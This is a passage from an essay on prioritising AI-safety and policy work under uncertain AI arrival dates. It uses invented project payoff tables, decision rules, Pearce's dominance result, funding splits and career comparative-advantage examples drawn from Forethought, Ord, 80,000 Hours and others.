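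| Value of the future (all four multiplied) | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

The future is therefore worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027 on Mia's figures, and 54% more on Will's. If the two dates were equally likely, someone working against takeover should aim at 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least that much more than in 2035. Mia and Will both rate 2035 well above 2045, though Mia's gap is smaller than it appears from her printed result, because her four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16.

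Mia's estimate for concentrated power is an example of their reasoning. For 2027, she gave the US an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could resist it, and China a 10% chance. She put the chance of a coup in a dominant US at 22% and of extreme concentration of power under a dominant China at about 50%. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. For 2045, she lowered the chance of a coup in a dominant US to 7% but raised the chance of Chinese dominance to 50%.

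Forethought says that extreme concentration of power is the main drawback of early arrival, but in the table it accounts for only a 5–8% difference between 2027 and 2035. Most of the gap comes from the rows on values and on thinking and bargaining, which are the hardest to estimate. Mia calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and Will was particularly unsure about thinking and bargaining. If Mia had raised her 2027 figures for these two rows by eight points each, 2027 would have come out slightly ahead of 2035.

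The paper warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, "could easily lead us to switch" to rating early arrival highest. The initial expectation was that later arrival would mean a better future, but that changed after considering how much more likely China was to lead.

These estimates don't change which of the three invented projects to choose. Multiplying each project's values by either author's estimates still leaves B as the best choice when the probabilities are 20%, 40% and 40%, and A when they are 50%, 30% and 20%.

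### How much a unit of work achieves

The amount of other work on the problem can matter much more. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. In the earlier comparison of a testing team with a graduate programme, a unit of work counted 3.3 times as much in 2027 as in 2035, and 4.5 times less in 2045, because the field was growing. If A, B and R measure work done, adjusting them in the same way changes several of the results.

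| Rule | Choice before adjustment | Choice after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | R | R |
| Minimax regret | R | A |
| Robust satisficing, threshold 3.5 | R | A and R tie |
| Expected value at 20/40/40 | B | A |
| Expected value at 50/30/20 | A | A |

Minimax regret now gives a different answer, so people who avoid probabilities still need to estimate leverage. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the middle and late cases, B has the highest expected value again only when the chance of early arrival is below about 6%.

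The adjustment is reasonable for a researcher who can start work immediately, but much less reasonable for a funder. Forethought expects skilled people to be scarcer than money if AI arrives early. If it arrives later, funders can expand projects gradually and may also be able to hire AI workers. Forethought therefore suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers focus on earlier dates, and that funders trying to prevent takeover focus on dates closer to 2035.

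For work that improves the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends aiming at later arrival dates, such as 2045, because it expects a takeover to be less likely if AI arrives late. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 50% with AI arriving in 2027 and 80% with AI arriving in 2045, the same improvement would be worth 1.6 times as much at the later date. But Forethought expects the safety community to have less influence over AI projects by then, especially if governments or Chinese companies run them, so the improvement might be smaller.

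## Whether robust options are mediocre at every arrival date

A project that keeps some value at every arrival date may do so only by being mediocre at all of them. Project R, for example, is worse than project A if transformative AI arrives in 2027, and worse than project B if it arrives in 2035 or 2045.

Ranking second at every arrival date isn't a flaw in itself, because funders have to choose a project before they know the date. But they can also split the budget between projects. If value is proportional to spending, putting half the budget into A and half into B gives half of each project's value.

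| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Project B | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Project R | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Half on A, half on B | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The split is worth more than R at every arrival date, which makes R a dominated option. Any other split that gives A between 40% and 70% of the money also beats R at every date. For example, R might be a policy handbook with a few chapters on emergency plans for 2027 and a few on treaties for the 2040s. Two separate books, each written by someone who cared about only one of those dates, might serve readers better whether AI arrived early or late.

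R won under maximin and minimax regret only because the split wasn't on the list. The split's worst value is 5, compared with 4 for R, and its largest regret is 5, compared with 7.

Checking whether a mix beats an option at every date requires no forecast, which is useful because forecasters disagree so much about AI. It also requires no estimate of leverage. Someone who thinks each point matters three times as much in 2027 would triple every figure in the early column, and the split would still beat R. Changes in leverage altered the choice under minimax regret, but they can't put R ahead of the split at any date.

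### Pearce's result

The split also explains why R didn't have the highest expected value under any forecast. The split's expected value is the average of A's and B's, so either A or B must do at least as well as the split, which always does better than R. For the same reason, no option that a mix beats at every date can have the highest expected value.

The reverse also holds. If no mix of the alternatives beats an option at every date, then that option is best, or tied for best, under some forecast. This follows from a game theory result in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, where Pearce (1984) proved that a strategy is a best response to some belief about the opponents unless a mixture of strategies does better against everything the opponents might do. Here the projects are the strategies, the arrival date is the opponent's move and a forecast is the belief.

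Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, credits Abraham Wald with a related result in the 1940s, before Pearce's. Battigalli's example has two possible cases. One option yields 4 in the first case and 1 in the second, another yields 1 and 4, and a third yields 2 in both. An even mixture of the first two options averages 2.5 in each case, which is better than the third option's guaranteed 2. Whatever probabilities someone assigns to the two cases, one of the first two options has a higher expected value than the third.

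The proof uses a theorem of John von Neumann's. Imagine that one player picks a mix of projects, and an opponent then picks the arrival date that makes the mix's lead over R as small as possible. Von Neumann's theorem implies that the largest lead the first player can guarantee is the same as if the opponent had moved first and picked a forecast:

largest guaranteed lead of a mix over R = smallest shortfall of R from the best project under any forecast

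If the left side is zero or less, no mix beats R at every date. The right side is then zero or less too, so there is a forecast under which R is at least as good as every other option.

For the R in the table, both sides equal 0.58. A mix of 46% A and 54% B beats R by at least 0.58 at every date. The forecast most favorable to R puts the chance of early arrival at one in six, middle arrival at five in six and late arrival at zero. Under that forecast, A and B are each worth 5 and R is worth 4.42, which is 0.58 less.

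In game theory, mixing means choosing at random. Someone who tossed a coin between A and B would get either 10 or nothing if AI arrived in 2027, for an average of 5. A funder who split the budget evenly would get 5 for certain, if value is proportional to money. Pearce's proof covers a finite list of strategies, and *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends it to any compact set, such as the set of projects of every size from nothing to the whole budget.

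Someone who trusts a single forecast should still put everything into whichever project does best under it, since a mix can never do better than its best part. The split suits people who can't decide between forecasts. If the two candidate forecasts are 20/40/40 and 50/30/20, the split falls short of the best project by at most 1.4 points, compared with 2.8 for A and 2.4 for B.

### A robust option that passes

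Suppose project S is worth 6, 5 and 5 at the three dates. Like R, it ranks second each time. But a mix of A and B beats S in 2027 only if more than 60% goes to A, and in 2035 only if less than 50% does, so no mix beats S at both dates. By Pearce's result, S must then be the best choice under some forecast. One such forecast gives the three dates probabilities of 20%, 75% and 5%, which makes the expected value of S 5.2, compared with 5.1 for both A and B.

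So a project can be second at every date and still be the best choice before the date is known. This answers the simplest version of the worry but only weakly supports S. S comes first only if the probability of early arrival is between 14% and 25%, that of middle arrival is between 62% and 86%, and that of late arrival is below 12.5%. Less than 1% of the ways to divide probability among the three dates meet these conditions, and S never leads by more than 0.17. Ord gives early arrival less than 10%, and the AI Futures Project's range of 35–65% for its own milestone is well above 25%, so S would not come first under either forecast.

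The result also depends on which dates are included. If AI could also arrive at the end of 2030, when A was worth 5, B was worth 2 and R was worth 4.2, a mix would need more than 73% on A to beat R in 2030 and less than 70% on A to beat it in 2045. No mix can do both, so R would pass the test. Robust work is most likely to be worth choosing when the urgent specialised projects are already out of date and the slow ones are not yet producing much. Three dates spaced eight and ten years apart could easily miss such a period.

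### Compromise and redirection

R and S are fixed compromises, because someone decides at the start how much each will do for every date. Other resources are robust because people can redirect them. A team of versatile policy experts could spend all its time on emergency plans if AI seemed close, or on treaties if AI seemed far off. 80,000 Hours' *Help build the effective altruism community* calls community-building robust because the community includes people willing to switch to whatever turns out to be most urgent. It admits that this may sound self-promotional, because 80,000 Hours is part of that community.

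If redirecting a resource always captures 80% of the value of the best project for each date, the resource is worth 8, 4.8 and 9.6 at the three dates. Its expected value is 7.36 under both the 20/40/40 and the 50/30/20 probabilities, which is higher than B's 7.2 under the first and A's 6.6 under the second. No mix of A and B comes close to matching it at every date.

This result depends heavily on the 80% figure. Below about 78%, B would win under the first forecast, and below about 72%, A would win under the second. Below about 55%, a mix of A and B would beat the resource at every date. The 80% may be too high, because people lose time when they change subject and are usually worse at the new one than someone who has spent years on it.

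Early arrival is the hardest case for a flexible resource because it leaves the least time to redirect it. Suppose the resource is worth only 2 in 2027, and 4.8 and 9.6 at the two later dates. A mix of 22% A and 78% B is worth 2.2, 5.6 and 9.8, which is more at every date, so the flexible resource is dominated. It is no longer dominated if its 2027 value rises to 2.4, but that value must reach 7.2 for it to rank first under both forecasts.

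An early value of 2 is realistic for money. In Cook and Corlouer's model, funders with a year's warning can spend only 20% of what they have, and 20% of A's early value is 2. The early value of skilled people depends on whether they already work in the field. An experienced interpretability team can try a new problem within weeks, so its early value might be near 8. A new fellowship still has to find and train its people, which is why the cohort in the earlier calculation added up to 613 researcher-years by the end of 2045 but only 24 by the end of 2027. Flexible capacity that doesn't exist yet therefore has a payoff profile much like B's, and calling it robust is misleading because it would do little in the early case.

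The direction in which people switch also matters. One point in the comments on Lawsen (2023), *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, is that people who learn that AI is coming soon only because it has just arrived can no longer switch, whereas people who learn that it will take longer still have time to. People who can switch easily therefore have some reason to start with urgent work, as long as their slower projects can wait.

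### Crowded projects and small budgets

The mixing test assumes that half the money buys half the value. But funders usually pay for a project's best opportunities first, so the first half of the budget should buy more value than the second. Projects like A would probably run out of good uses for money fastest, since Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before an early arrival.

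Mixes do better when returns diminish. If value grows with the square root of spending, half the budget buys 71% of a project's value, and the even split is worth 7.1, 7.1 and 9.9. The split then has a higher expected value than A or B alone under both forecasts, so even someone who fully trusts one forecast should divide the money.

But diminishing returns also make R worth funding. Dividing the budget equally among A, B and R is worth 8.1, 8.4 and 11.0 at the three dates, which is more each time than splitting it equally between A and B. Under the 20/40/40 forecast, the best division gives B 56%, R 23% and A 21%, whereas R would get nothing if returns were proportional. The square root exaggerates this effect because it makes the first small grant to any project extremely productive. With a gentler curve, R might still get nothing.

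Fixed costs have the opposite effect. Suppose each project must spend $200,000 on things like recruitment and premises before it achieves anything, and that its value then rises in proportion to the money left. This makes little difference to a funder with $20 million. An even split is worth 4.95, 4.95 and 6.9, and R is still dominated. A funder with $1 million spends a fifth of the budget on each project's fixed costs, so an even split is worth only 3.75, 3.75 and 5.25. No other split guarantees more than 3.75, whereas R guarantees 4.

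For the small funder, R would still never have the highest expected value, since A or B alone would beat it under any forecast. But R is the best option if the funder wants a guarantee. In general, no split of A and B beats R at every date once each project's fixed costs exceed about 10% of the budget. The case against robust compromises is therefore strongest for large funders, who can afford several specialised projects at once.

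Some projects are almost indivisible. A half-written book has no readers, and someone who spends only half a career in a ministry may never reach a post with any power. An individual choosing between such projects faces the same problem as the small funder, to a greater degree.

### Who should hold the mix

Ord thinks that the people and governments preparing for advanced AI should together cover every plausible arrival date, while individuals specialise. He compares this to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten years or more. The town needs both an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to build them, but each official can work on just one.

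On this view, people who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or reach an influential position shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends a similar "portfolio approach" to communities with shared aims, in which members are more willing to specialise, spread out more and consider their comparative advantage.

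Comparative advantage makes specialising better than it looked in the first table. Suppose an experienced researcher gets full value from project A but only half from project B, while a student gets full value from B but only half from A. Both are equally good at R. Their combined results are as follows:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher does A, student does B | 10 | 10 | 14 |
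| Each spends half their time on A and half on B | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Both do R | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The pair does best at every date when each person specialises. If each instead hedges alone by splitting their time, they lose a quarter of the value, and in the early and middle cases they do worse than two people working on R. Someone who insists on covering every date alone is therefore probably better off with one robust project than with two half-time specialised ones.

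Career stage is one of the main sources of comparative advantage. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior official already has influence that could matter in 2027, whereas a new graduate may have very little until the 2030s. They could therefore be right to aim at different dates even if they agree about when transformative AI will arrive.

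Differences in ability can also outweigh differences in forecasts. The better option is worth about 1.6 times as much as the other under either forecast (B at 20/40/40, A at 50/30/20), so a person who is 1.7 times as good at one of them should choose it under both. Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, reached a similar conclusion about doctorates. A forecast current in early 2023 implied that a six-year delay would leave a career with 45% of its value, if work after AGI counted for nothing. Becoming 2.2 times as effective would make up for the delay. The right doctorate might have that effect for some people and be a waste of time for others. Lawsen also pointed out that doctoral students produce research, so a doctorate isn't simply a delay.

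### Whether a community can coordinate

A mix beats R only if people carry it out. If ten people share the 50/30/20 forecast and each picks the project with the highest expected value, all ten will choose A. Together they produce 100 points in 2027, 40 in 2035 and 20 in 2045. Ten people on R would have produced 40, 45 and 50. The group has therefore given up a lot of protection against late arrival without anyone deciding that it should.

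The ten are still right by their own forecast if returns are proportional, but if returns diminish, some of them would do more good outside A. Under the square-root rule, the best division for that forecast is 54% on A, 24% on R and 22% on B. This doesn't require central planning if people can see what others are doing, because each newcomer would notice that A was crowded and consider R and B.

One commenter on Lawsen's post thought that the community should estimate how many of its members should do doctorates, and lower the number as expected arrival dates get closer. Lawsen doubted that deciding such shares first is usually a sensible way to allocate people, but didn't argue the point in detail. Another commenter suggested that someone who gives equal chances to AI arriving within ten years, in the medium term and later might want about 70% of effort on the first period and 15% on each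 of the others, since the community can have more impact if AI comes soon. Lawsen replied that there are also reasons to expect more impact if AI comes later. People working just before AGI arrives will know much better what it looks like, and experienced research leaders may become more useful as a growing field fills up with juniors who need direction.

Estimating the right shares is of little use unless people know the current ones. Ord suspects that the safety community has gone beyond hedging against early arrival and is now betting on it, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know the full range of work. One person who replied to him thought the opposite, at least for problems other than alignment, having seen almost no research on how to solve them if AI came soon. Neither gave a count. A survey asking organisations when they expected their current projects to pay off would be fairly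 cheap, and would show newcomers where they were most needed.

Disagreement about forecasts may already partly coordinate the field's work. If half the field expects AI soon and works on A, while the other half expects it late and works on B, the field splits its work evenly even though nobody is hedging. That split lasts only while people disagree. If careers and grants moved as quickly as forecasts did after METR's November report, the field could abandon much of its slow work because of a single document.

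### Robust choices for individuals

The clearest argument for individuals to choose robust work is *Enough about AI timelines*, an essay by the leader of PauseAI US, which lobbies and protests for an indefinite pause on building more powerful AI. The essay tells readers to "Pick a timeline-robust intervention." It describes people who drop a promising project because its impact might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that is usually worse. They forget that the first project would have done some good every year until then, and that AI may arrive later than their median date.

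This is a good argument against changing plans too often, and it gives R an advantage that the tables leave out. Someone working on R can ignore new forecasts, while someone who always follows the latest forecast loses time at each switch. Under either forecast above, R overtakes the best specialised project if a person would otherwise lose more than about a third of their working time to switching. But a specialist who picks B and sticks with it loses no time to switching either, so the argument favours R mainly for people who know they would find it hard to ignore new forecasts.

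PauseAI's campaign is harder to assess, and its leader has an obvious interest in recommending it. The essay calls the proposal robust because it doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become. That may be true of the demand, but the campaign also needs time to win over legislators, and thirteen months may not be enough. A successful pause would also change the arrival date, so a table with one column per date would have to use the dates when AI would have arrived without the pause. On that basis, a campaign that succeeded by mid-2027 could be extremely valuable in the early case, while one that succeeded in 2029 would be worth something only in the other two.

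A commenter on the essay agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, but thought better forecasts would still be very useful, partly because forecasts have already drawn governments' attention to AI risk. Forecasts also help a community choose its mix of work, even if most of its members are right not to change their own plans.

Other advice to choose robustly in fact favours specialising. In *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a first-year university student advises readers to make decisions that are "good enough across the range of plausible futures". The student compares rushing into technical research, worth 5 if AI comes soon and 2 if it takes longer, with staying at university to build foundations, worth 0 if AI comes soon and 50 if it takes longer. If the two cases are equally likely, rushing has an expected value of 3.5 and staying has 25. Staying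 remains better until the chance of AI coming soon reaches about 91%. On these invented figures, the student should stay at university, a specialised choice that is worth nothing if AI comes soon, and rely on more experienced people to cover that case.
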